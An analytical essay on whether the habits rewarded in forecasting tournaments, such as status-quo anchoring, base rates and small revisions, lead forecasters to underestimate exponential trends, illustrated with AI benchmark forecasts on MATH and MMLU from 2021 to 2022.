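# Do Forecasting-Tournament Habits Understate Fast Technological Change?

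## Forecasting tournaments and the habits they reward

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people put probabilities on future events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The best-known tournaments ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from the US intelligence community. Some of the volunteers were unusually accurate and became known as superforecasters. Researchers now collect their judgments on subjects far from the original ones, including the pace of artificial intelligence.

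Researchers link good forecasters' accuracy to their habits of starting from the present situation, asking how often similar events have happened before, and changing their minds often but by small amounts. Critics argue that the same habits lead people to predict too little change when a technology improves by a constant multiple every year. Whether this criticism is fair depends first on what the habits helped people predict and how strong the evidence for that is.

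### How a tournament works

Every question has a closing date and wording precise enough to settle the answer afterwards. In 2012, for example, forecasters had to judge whether China would have a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu that year, and the organisers defined "significant" as at least 20 infections and five casualties. A forecaster enters a probability, say 10%, and may change it on any day until the question closes. Each forecast stands until it is changed, and the final score is an average over days, so forecasters gain by noticing early that the odds have shifted.

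The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. The tournaments used the original version, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, counting the outcome that occurred as 1 and the others as 0. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a forecaster who says that an event is 90% likely. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way, and the worst possible score is 2. Many later studies count only one of the two outcomes, which halves all these figures.

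Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event is 80% likely. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.32, reporting 100% gives 0.40 and reporting 50% gives 0.50. The honest report has the lowest expected score, which is why statisticians call the rule "proper". Because forecasters choose their own questions and some questions are easier than others, researchers usually compare each forecaster with the average on the same question, in units of standard deviation.

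### The Good Judgment Project

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began collecting predictions from political experts in the 1980s. His 2005 book covered about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, who had trouble beating even simple statistical models. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency for the US intelligence services, had five university groups compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree or close to one, and won.

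*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts. It beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other research teams by 40%. The official entry was a weighted average of many people's forecasts, which an algorithm then pushed further away from 50%. Tetlock and colleagues credit this weighting and adjustment with a gain of about 35% over plain averaging, and better recruits, training and group work with roughly 10% each. The largest gain therefore came from calculations the researchers applied to the forecasts afterwards, part of which made the averages less cautious.

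According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, the project picked its superforecasters solely by their rank at the end of a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions. The top 2% qualified, which after the first year meant 60 people, whom the project put into five teams of 12. Several experts whom Tetlock's group consulted expected the superforecasters' luck to run out, but they kept their lead. In the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month, their scores (lower is better) averaged 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last, compared with 0.40 and 0.16 for ordinary teams with training. Some of that gap must reflect being teamed with other superforecasters, since the elite teams also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 for regular teams.

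Better evidence that skill persists comes from people outside the elite teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 forecasters over two years and 199 questions. After 25 questions had closed, they identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the tournament. AI Impacts, in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports a correlation of 0.65 between one year's performance and the next, and finds that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. Luck alone would produce far less persistence than these sources report.

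### Starting from the status quo

The no-change forecast is the prediction that a quantity will stay at its present value or that the present state of affairs will continue, such as the president remaining in office or the central bank leaving the currency alone. In the tournaments it was usually right. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found that the status quo held in 77% of the project's questions that had one, counting the re-election of an incumbent as no change.

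When most questions end without change, knowing that rate improves a forecaster's Brier score considerably (lower is better). Suppose 23% of a set of yes-or-no questions end in change. Saying 50% every time scores 0.50. Ruling out change every time scores 0.46, because each miss adds the full 2 points. Saying 23% every time scores about 0.35. Participants in the 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues averaged 0.30, on questions where spreading probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.53. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but much of the ordinary skill in these tournaments seems to have been knowing how rarely things change. Ruling out change is a useful starting point, but as a final forecast it scores little better than a coin toss.

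The project's experiments did not isolate this habit. The closest they came was a first-season training module on thinking through scenarios, in which researchers warned forecasters, among many other things, against predicting too much change. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that people randomly assigned to the module scored 11% better than untrained forecasters. It is unknown how much of that improvement came from the one warning. The case for the habit rests mainly on the 77% figure, which describes the questions.

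### Base rates from a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares the present one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. To estimate how likely a leader is to lose power this year, a forecaster might first find what share of leaders in similar countries lost power in a typical year, then consider the details of the present case.

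Here the evidence includes a real experiment, and the project repeated it for four seasons. The researchers assigned forecasters at random to a training module of less than an hour or to no training. The module covered reference classes and base rates, averaging several estimates, statistical models and common biases. Chang and colleagues report these average Brier scores for people working alone:

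| Season | No training | Training in probability | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These gains are modest, but remarkable for an hour's work whose benefit lasted most of a year. The module taught several principles together, so in the fourth season the researchers tried to find out which mattered by asking trained forecasters to tick boxes for the principles behind each written explanation. Forecasts accompanied by the 580 explanations that cited a comparison class had an average standardised score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.37 for those with explanations from trained forecasters who ticked nothing and 0.49 for those with explanations from the control group. No other principle had so clear a link with accuracy. But forecasters chose when to cite a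 comparison class, and presumably did so when good ones were available, so the gap probably overstates what the habit adds by itself.

The first version of the project's training, as Mellers and colleagues describe it, taught forecasters to extrapolate over time when a variable was continuous. The H in the training's acronym, CHAMP, stood for "historical trends", but by the third season the researchers had changed this to "hunt for the right information".

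In September 2011, forecasters had to judge whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. The best of them began near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered the figure as quiet weeks went by. The arithmetic was sound, since at a steady rate a 20% chance over four months leaves only about 5% for the last month. But on December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%, respectively, would have earned those scores. One miss is no argument against base rates, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But starting from a base rate and lowering it as time passes hurts accuracy only in cases where something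 does change.

### Small, frequent revisions

Incremental updating means revising a forecast often and by small amounts. Atanasov and colleagues studied it across 481 questions from all four seasons, in 515 forecasters who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. To avoid circular results, they randomly split each person's questions in half, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated the split 50 times.

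The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, a first estimate and one revision, which changed the estimate by 20 percentage points. Smaller revisions were associated with better (lower) Brier scores. For an otherwise average forecaster, revisions of 10 points predicted a score of 0.33, and revisions of 31 points predicted 0.39. Revising often was associated with a similar improvement. People who made small, frequent revisions averaged 0.29, while those who made large, rare ones averaged 0.43. Superforecasters, who worked in elite teams, made 5.1 forecasts per question and revised by 11 points on average.

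Even on world politics, forecasters reacted a little too weakly to news. Atanasov and colleagues recomputed everyone's last forecasts as if each revision had been smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% made scores 0.3% better. Larger revisions would have helped 65% of participants. Those who updated in small steps would have gained more than the average forecaster, but still less than 1%.

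Small steps went with accuracy mostly because the people who took them had better first estimates and so had less to correct. Step size predicted the accuracy of the first forecast much more strongly than that of the last, whereas frequent updaters began no better than others and improved as they went. Training was randomly assigned, which adds some causal evidence. Trained forecasters took steps 12% smaller, and the researchers estimate that this accounted for 29% of the benefit of training, with a wide margin of error (9% to 55%). They suspect that base rates are part of the reason, since a forecaster with a stable anchor gives less weight to each new headline. If so, the value of small steps depends on how good the anchor is. Atanasov and Himmelstein make the related point that the marks of skill known from this whole literature are correlations, more useful to an organiser looking for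 talent than to a forecaster trying to improve.

### Questions that close within months

All of this evidence comes from one kind of question. The intelligence agency chose the topics, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria, whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt, and whether North Korea would test a nuclear device. Timing mattered for 92% of the questions, as it does whenever forecasters must say if something will happen by a given date. The median question stayed open for 81 days. Some questions concerned numbers, such as whether the price of Brent crude oil would pass $115 a barrel. Mellers and colleagues observe that a numerate forecaster would look at the distance to the target and at how often the price moves that far in the time allowed, which is a good approach for a price that wanders up and down.

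Atanasov and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to settings where large shifts are far more common, such as professional sport and clinical drug trials. They think it unlikely that calm subject matter explains their result, since the tournaments covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. Their own breakdown gives this only limited support. Small updates clearly predicted accuracy on time-bound questions that ended in no change. On all other questions the link was about a third as strong and statistically indistinguishable from zero, in a sample of only 165 forecasters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say the early tournaments were good at tracking the odds of short-run events that anyone can verify. They infer from those tournaments that even in contests about existential risks, or threats to humanity's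 survival, the heroes are more likely to be "short-range belief updaters" than long-view visionaries.

Questions about technology are often different because they concern a quantity that keeps growing. An exponential trend grows by a constant multiple per unit of time, as in 100, 200, 400, 800. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Something that triples every year has a doubling time of log 2 / log 3 years, or about seven and a half months. The projected value is the present value times 2 raised to the power of elapsed time divided by doubling time. An exponential trend curves upward ever more steeply on an ordinary chart but is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples take up equal space and the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 400 to 800.

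A quantity that doubles every year grows by about 17% over 81 days, so a forecaster who predicts no change will often face little penalty. Over three years, the quantity grows eightfold.

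## Why these habits could understate fast growth

Nuño Sempere, himself a forecaster and a member of the group Samotsvety, argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that practice on short questions may teach people rules that fail on long ones. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next three months but may be a bad one for the next ten years. Forecasters can see that such an intuition works without knowing where it came from, so they may not notice when it stops applying. Practice does little to correct this, because a ten-year question gives feedback only once, after ten years. Sempere adds that today's forecasters have lived through relative technological stagnation and may have adapted to it, much as start-ups adapted to low interest rates.

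His example is a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or another large catastrophe. On average 50 years pass before one happens, and until then the people who say 2% have a worse record than the people who say zero. Under the Brier score, the 2% forecaster gets a penalty of 0.0008 in every quiet year and the zero forecaster gets none. In the year of the catastrophe their penalties are 1.92 and 2. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, the 2% forecaster trails for 49 years and then finishes ahead by 0.04. A four-year tournament would include no catastrophe 92% of the time, and would then rank the zero forecaster first. For rare extreme events, Karger and colleagues recommend scoring by the logarithm of the probability instead, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts zero on something that happens.

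### A quantity that doubles every six months

Unlike a rare catastrophe, fast growth shows up in the data all the time, so a critic has to explain how someone can watch a quantity grow and still underestimate its future growth. Suppose the quantity doubles every six months and stands at 1 today. The table compares the trend, a no-change forecast, and two ways of averaging them.

| Time ahead | Trend | No change | Average in plain numbers | Average on a logarithmic scale |
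|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.41 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| 1 year | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 years | 16 | 1 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 4 years | 256 | 1 | 128.5 | 16 |

Over three months, the no-change forecast misses growth of 41%, but this often does not hurt the forecaster's score. If the question is whether the quantity will at least double by the closing date, people who expect no change and people who follow the trend both correctly answer no. Over two years, the no-change forecast misses a 16-fold rise. If the question is whether the quantity will reach ten times its present value, someone who is certain of no change gets the worst possible Brier score.

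Real series also fluctuate randomly, which further hides the mistake on short questions. A steady trend adds up in proportion to time, while random moves add up only with the square root of time. Suppose the trend and the typical random move are both half a doubling per quarter. After one quarter, nobody can easily tell growth from luck. After eight quarters, the trend has contributed four doublings and the random moves typically about 1.4. In a tournament of short questions, forecasters will rarely lose points for ignoring a trend or learn to look for one.

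Forecasters can stay close to the status quo for decades and do well when what they are predicting barely changes, so a long horizon alone does not make a question risky. Sempere cites a 2023 study in which experts predicted "slow-motion variables" in world politics 25 years ahead and earned an average Brier score of only 0.07.

### Meeting the trend halfway

Forecasters who anchor on the status quo usually still predict some change, starting from the present value and moving part of the way towards the trend. How much this understates growth depends on whether they measure that distance on a linear or a logarithmic scale. A quantity that doubles twice a year grows from 1 to 16 in two years. Halfway on a linear scale is 8.5, which the quantity reaches about five and a half months before the two years are up. Halfway on a logarithmic scale is 4, which it reaches a year before the end.

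The gap between the two compromises grows with time. The plain average is always at least half the trend value, so it never falls more than one doubling behind. The logarithmic average halves the growth rate, so it falls further behind the trend over time.

Either compromise can be reasonable. For someone who thinks a flat line and the trend are equally likely, 8.5 is the average of the two, although they should then expect an outcome near 1 or 16. A forecast of 4 makes sense for someone who expects the quantity to grow at half its past rate, but that is a specific claim about the future and needs a better reason than a wish to be moderate.

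Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and takes part in a forecasting panel, scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, but his own forecasts had also been too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether progress would stay on the faster trend that had begun the year before or fall back to the older one, and his forecasts were "often halfway between the two". If an older trend doubles every year and a newer one every six months, a forecast halfway between them would be three doublings in two years, or 8-fold growth instead of the newer trend's 16-fold. His guess was defensible when he made it, and one miss does not show that it was unreasonable.

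Todd also admits to misreading the scale. On a logarithmic curve, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Counting each doubling as an equal step can work only for low scores, because a score of 60% cannot double.

### The lag from small revisions

Incremental updating can produce an error of its own, even in someone who looks at every new figure. Suppose a forecaster keeps an estimate of how large the quantity is and, whenever a new reading arrives, moves the estimate a fraction *a* of the way towards it. Measure distances in doublings, and let the quantity grow by *g* doublings between readings. Call the gap that remains after a revision *d*. By the time of the next reading, growth has widened the gap to *d* + *g*. The revision closes the fraction *a* of that and leaves (1 − *a*)(*d*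 + *g*). The gap therefore settles where

*d* = (1 − *a*)(*d* + *g*), which gives *d* = *g*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

If a quantity doubles every six months and a forecaster revises every quarter, *g* is 0.5. A forecaster who closes 25% of the gap at each revision ends up 0.5 × 0.75/0.25 = 1.5 doublings behind, so the true value is about 2.8 times the estimate. Each revision then closes half a doubling, but the next quarter's growth adds half a doubling back, so the forecaster never catches up.

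| Share of the gap closed | How often | Doublings behind | Estimate too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | Quarterly | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| One quarter | Quarterly | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| One tenth | Quarterly | 4.5 | 23 |
| One quarter | Monthly | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The bottom row matters for judging superforecasters, who revise in small steps but often. Small steps lengthen the lag and frequent ones shorten it, so the formula alone doesn't show that superforecasters trail a trend by much. A forecast that nobody revises, however, falls further behind for as long as the trend lasts. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, makes a related complaint about a Forecasting Research Institute comparison of human and AI forecasters. It objects that the comparison froze the human forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters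 work.

The lag also takes time to build up. A forecaster who starts with a correct estimate and closes a quarter of the gap each quarter is about 0.4 doublings behind after the first revision, 1.0 after a year and 1.35 after two years. Most tournament questions would have closed long before then. A forecaster who also assumes the quantity will stay at its estimated level misses future growth on top of the full lag. For a forecast two years ahead, the total error is 5.5 doublings, which makes the answer 45 times too low.

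This model describes someone who treats each reading as partly noise around a fixed level, which works well for an approval rating. The tournament forecasters who took small steps were revising probabilities, and the evidence about them does not show that they would track a growing quantity this way.

The steady lag disappears if the forecaster tracks the growth rate as well as the level. For example, a forecaster might accept the latest reading, start by assuming no growth, and each quarter move the estimated growth rate 25% of the way towards the observed rate. If the true rate is 0.5 doublings a quarter, the estimate is 0.34 after a year, which implies 6.6-fold growth over the next two years. After two years it is 0.45, which implies 12-fold growth, and it continues to approach the true rate, which implies 16-fold growth. Cautious updating causes little lasting error when the quantity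 being estimated is roughly constant, as the growth rate is here.

The estimated growth rate also lags when growth speeds up. If the growth rate rises by *h* each quarter, the estimate is too low by *h*(1 − *a*)/*a*, by the same algebra. Todd also lists this among his mistakes, writing that he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

### How badly people judge compound growth

The discussion so far assumes that the forecaster knows what the trend implies, but many people do not. Psychologists have studied the resulting mistakes, known as exponential growth bias, since the 1970s. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the best-known early experiment in 1975, asking people to extend growing series by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

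Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, express that result as a formula. When a series grows as e^(*bx*), people continue it as though it grew as (αe^(β*b*))^*x*, where α is a personal constant, usually 1 or a little more, and β is the share of the exponent that the person takes into account. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the paper's example, the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975 should reach 22,026 by 1980, but a person with α at 1 and β at 0.20 would predict about 400. With the same values, a person would predict a 1.7-fold rise over two years for a quantity that doubles every six months and so actually rises 16-fold. Averaging the trend with no change on a logarithmic scale, with 80% of the weight on no change, would give the same answer.

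More data did not fix the problem, as Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. Inverting the series so that they fell instead of rising worked better. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 Utrecht students falling series, gave them 30 seconds for each and told them not to calculate. When students predicted the value for 1980, the median share of the exponent rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and about a quarter of them answered correctly. A second group, asked when the series would fall to a given level, did better still, and even the weaker answers were only about two years out. Technology forecasters can often make the same switch by asking what a fixed amount of computing will cost or in which year a system will reach a given score.

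Later experiments found the same error in other settings. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that 521 participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth in noisy data. Mathematical knowledge and a logarithmic axis both reduced the error. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that early in the pandemic, Americans saw the spread of infections as roughly linear. Helping them work through the growth step by step reduced the error and raised their support for distancing. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) found that people are also poor judges of when they need such help, since the amount participants would pay for help with the arithmetic had almost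 nothing to do with how much it helped them.

These experiments tested ordinary people, mostly on quick guesses. Superforecasters have weeks, a spreadsheet and usually some mathematical training, which should shrink the error. The bias is therefore a plausible reason for the public to underestimate a technology, but a weaker one for superforecasters. It could still affect them if they use intuition to decide which trends to calculate. Some of the underestimation may be sensible, because real-world growth tends to meet limits. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that an S-curve may be the better model over long horizons.

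### The defence: a trend is a base rate too

Defenders of tournament methods answer that good forecasters already use trends. Sempere himself counts trend extrapolation as part of a pillar of Tetlock's kind of forecasting, and the project's early training taught people to extrapolate continuous variables. Karger and colleagues planned to remind participants in future tournaments how hard it has been for people to beat simple extrapolation algorithms. They also wanted forecasters to practise in simulated worlds, including climate models that stay close to their long-term trends and others that imply exponential change, though they admit that skills learned in one subject carry over poorly to another.

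On this view, the critics have misidentified the status quo. If a quantity has doubled every six months for years, the natural no-change forecast is that it will keep doubling at that rate. The growth rate can be the base rate, with past periods in the same series as the reference class. Someone who predicts a flat line for such a quantity has applied the method badly. This is a good defense of the method, but it doesn't show how forecasters use it in practice.

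Forecasters also have to choose a rate. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives an example from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which superforecasters and experts estimated long-run risks. Superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow 6.4% to 11% a year, while the research group Epoch expected 34% to 91%. Spending would double every 7 to 11 years at the superforecasters' rates and roughly every 1 to 2.4 years at Epoch's. Both expected growth, so they disagreed about which rate would last. The tournament's experts gave 5.7% to 19.5%, which suggests that the cause of the low estimates was not specific to superforecasters.

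Another part of the defence is that predicted breakthroughs often fail to arrive on time. Sempere quotes the writer Dan Luu's review of well-known futurists' records. Those who applied a few big ideas to every subject generally did poorly, whether or not the ideas were right. One of those ideas was that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, mattered above all else. The accurate futurists knew their subjects in depth and learned from earlier errors. This is good evidence against enthusiasm for exponential trends in general, but weaker evidence against fitting a line to one well-measured series.

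Not all predictions run late, either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a survey of AI researchers against events and found that the experts' median dates for 12 milestones were too early for six and too late for six. Twelve cases are weak evidence, however. A group whose dates were too late 70% of the time would still have about one chance in eight of being too late on six or fewer of the 12.

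Tetlock has a more general reason for modesty. In a 2015 passage that Sempere quotes, he agrees with Nassim Taleb and Daniel Kahneman that there is no evidence anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years out beyond the obvious. But ignorance is a reason to give a wide range of possible values, and a forecaster who responds to it by staying near today's value is giving a narrow one.

### Which reference class?

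Two careful forecasters can both start from base rates and reach very different estimates. Suppose a measure of some technology has at least doubled in each of the past six years, and the question is whether it will do so again. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If the reference class is the past six years of this series, the rule gives 7/8, or 88%. If the forecaster instead treats the question as one more predicted breakthrough, and knows of ten such predictions of which one came true on time, the rule gives 2/12, or 17%. Almost all of the difference comes from the choice of reference class, which forecasters have to make without a formula.

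Forecasters often call the use of reference classes the "outside view" and reasoning from the details of a case the "inside view". The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives these definitions and cites a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI, argues that the term "outside view" has spread far beyond this meaning. The things he has heard people call the outside view include trend extrapolation, deference to experts, unexplained prior beliefs and what he names the anti-weirdness heuristic, the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction to be true. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. His main objection is that speakers use the good reputation reference classes earned in research to support methods that nobody tested in that research. He wants people to drop the term and name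 the method they are using.

Trend extrapolation appears on both of Kokotajlo's lists because people call it the outside view when they simply extend a line, and the inside view when they argue for extending that particular line. A forecaster who dismisses a growth trend "on the outside view" may therefore be rejecting one outside view in favour of another. Kokotajlo says he loves both reference classes and trends.

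Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that people would only relabel whatever they were doing as reference-class forecasting. He proposed a test under which a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. He argued that the experiments favouring the outside view had people predict another case of the same kind, such as how late they would buy presents this year based on earlier years. Extending a line that has been straight for 20 years by another five would also pass the test. Another commenter objected that even this is a matter of degree, because someone has to judge that next year belongs with the last ten.

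Yudkowsky's test is useful for fast trends because it shows the limits of both the trend's own record and the broad class of predicted breakthroughs. A series that has doubled every six months for four years contains 16 separate quarters but only two separate two-year periods. A forecast of the next quarter therefore has many past cases to draw on, but a forecast of the next two years has only two, and the later one started from a level 16 times higher than the earlier one. The broad class of predicted breakthroughs is a poor match too, since most of its members were never measured series with a known growth rate. I would trust the trend most over periods that its own record covers several times.

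Other readers defended the term. One commenter thought that intellectuals in general still pay too little attention to outside views, and suggested saying "an" outside view, since any question has several. A critic who later reviewed the proposal on the forum LessWrong called it too absolute, and said that remembering the outside view had often improved their own judgments. Another reviewer kept the distinction but described it as reasoning from patterns versus reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either is better. Kokotajlo replied that it was sensible to adopt a milder version, in which people pause and say what they mean, but he stood by the stronger one.

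### Revisions that run in one direction

A forecaster's own revisions offer a check even when people can't agree on the right reference class. A sound forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Suppose someone says 30% today and thinks tomorrow's news is equally likely to be good or bad. If good news would raise the figure to 50%, bad news must lower it to 10%. Someone who expects the figure to rise whatever the news should raise it now. So nobody should be able to predict, from what the forecaster already knew, which way the next revision will go on average.

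The words "on average" are essential. In the earlier example, a 20% chance over four months shrinks to about 5% after three quiet months. Most revisions go down, but there is a 15% chance that the event happens in those three months, which would raise the probability to 100%. The two outcomes, weighted by their chances, average exactly 20%. Counting upward and downward revisions is not enough, because many small moves one way can balance one large move the other way.

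The forecaster who closes 25% of the gap each quarter fails this test badly. Once the lag has settled, every revision raises the estimate by half a doubling, so an onlooker can predict the next revision from the last. The error is also large, because catching up would take a single revision four times the usual size. In the geopolitical tournaments, by contrast, forecasters underreacted only slightly.

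A forecaster who rightly allows for the chance that a trend will break can revise upward many times in a row without having made a mistake. Suppose a quantity has a 90% chance of quadrupling over the next year and otherwise stays flat. Its expected value is 3.7 times today's level. Nine times in ten the forecaster revises up by 0.3, and one time in ten down by 2.7, so the revisions average to zero. If the risk of a break is 10% each year, there is a 43% chance of going eight years without one. A critic therefore has to show that the upward revisions were too large for the risk the forecaster had stated. A forecaster who predicted 2 in this example, and had to revise up by 2 year after year, would be much harder to defend.

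The test applies to probabilities and averages, but surveys about technology usually ask for a median, the value the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. If a quantity has a 40% chance of reaching 16 and a 60% chance of staying at 1, the median is 1, and news can only push it up. Upward revisions of medians are therefore weaker evidence of bias than upward revisions of averages. Forecasts about one technology also tend to be right or wrong together. If eight revisions were independent and each was equally likely to go up or down, all eight would go up by chance one time in 256. But when a single advance improves scores on eight AI tests, the eight revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

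## Forecasts of two AI tests, MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

The first well-documented case of forecasters expecting far too little AI progress dates from June 2022. In the summer of 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score AI systems. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it rose to 50.3%. Their forecast for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was also well below the actual score.

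### What the tests ask

MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics contests. One problem is to find how many different pairs of marbles someone can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones (the answer is seven). A system has to produce its own answer, which a program compares with the correct one. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and worked by hand (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

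The best AI system scored 6.9% on MATH, and making systems larger hardly helped. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated the relationship between size and accuracy and estimated that a system would need about 10^35 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to reach 40%. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had about 10^11. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that real progress would take new algorithms.

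MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and physics. One question asks which damaged blood vessel explains a patient's low calcium after thyroid surgery. Guessing among the four options scores 25%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that online workers without special knowledge scored 34.5%, and estimated that experts would score about 89.8% in their own fields. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and by the time of the contest the best score was just under 50%. Steinhardt co-authored both tests.

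### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt's group ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. It covered MATH, MMLU, a video recognition test, and a test of recognising images altered to fool the system. For each test, the 60 to 70 participants entered a probability distribution for the best published score on June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The prize pool was $5,000 per test, with more of the money on the later years. The contest closed at the end of September 2021, so nobody could revise a forecast during the nine months before the first results.

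| Benchmark | Combined forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance of containing them. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They had expected 52% by June 2025, but the best system came close to that score three years early. The errors in the other two forecasts were small, and on altered images the forecasters had expected too much progress.

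### How the MATH score jumped

The record score came from Minerva, a language model that Google built from its earlier model PaLM. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH. Further training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics raised this to 33.6%. The researchers then had the model solve each problem 64 times and took its most common answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. Model size mattered less, as a version about one-ninth as large reached 43.4% with the same training and voting method, though with more attempts per problem.

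The MATH forecasts therefore don't fit well with the criticism that forecasters ignore exponential trends. In 2021, forecasters had no series of past scores to extend. The only trend on record, which was how accuracy changed with model size, pointed to almost no progress, and extending it would have produced a worse forecast than the Hypermind crowd's.

Timing also made the miss larger, because Google published Minerva's score on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the best published score would probably still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast's range was still too narrow, since a single paper can raise a record a long way. AI systems had also improved more than the published record showed. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested a model that OpenAI had already released to the public, it scored 19.1%.

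Base rates from other newly released language tests could have helped forecasters. Hendrycks and colleagues had already noted in the MMLU paper that AI systems passed human performance on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year. AI systems passed it about as quickly on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder replacement. On LAMBADA, another language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of release. Forecasters had some reason to treat MATH as an exception, because its creators had shown that making models larger helped little. But this record should at least have led them to give wider ranges.

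Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record on several platforms, took part and came to a similar view. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), he writes that he gave too little weight to the base rate of fast progress on new language tests, and that he underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to the field.

### Careless forecasters or surprising progress?

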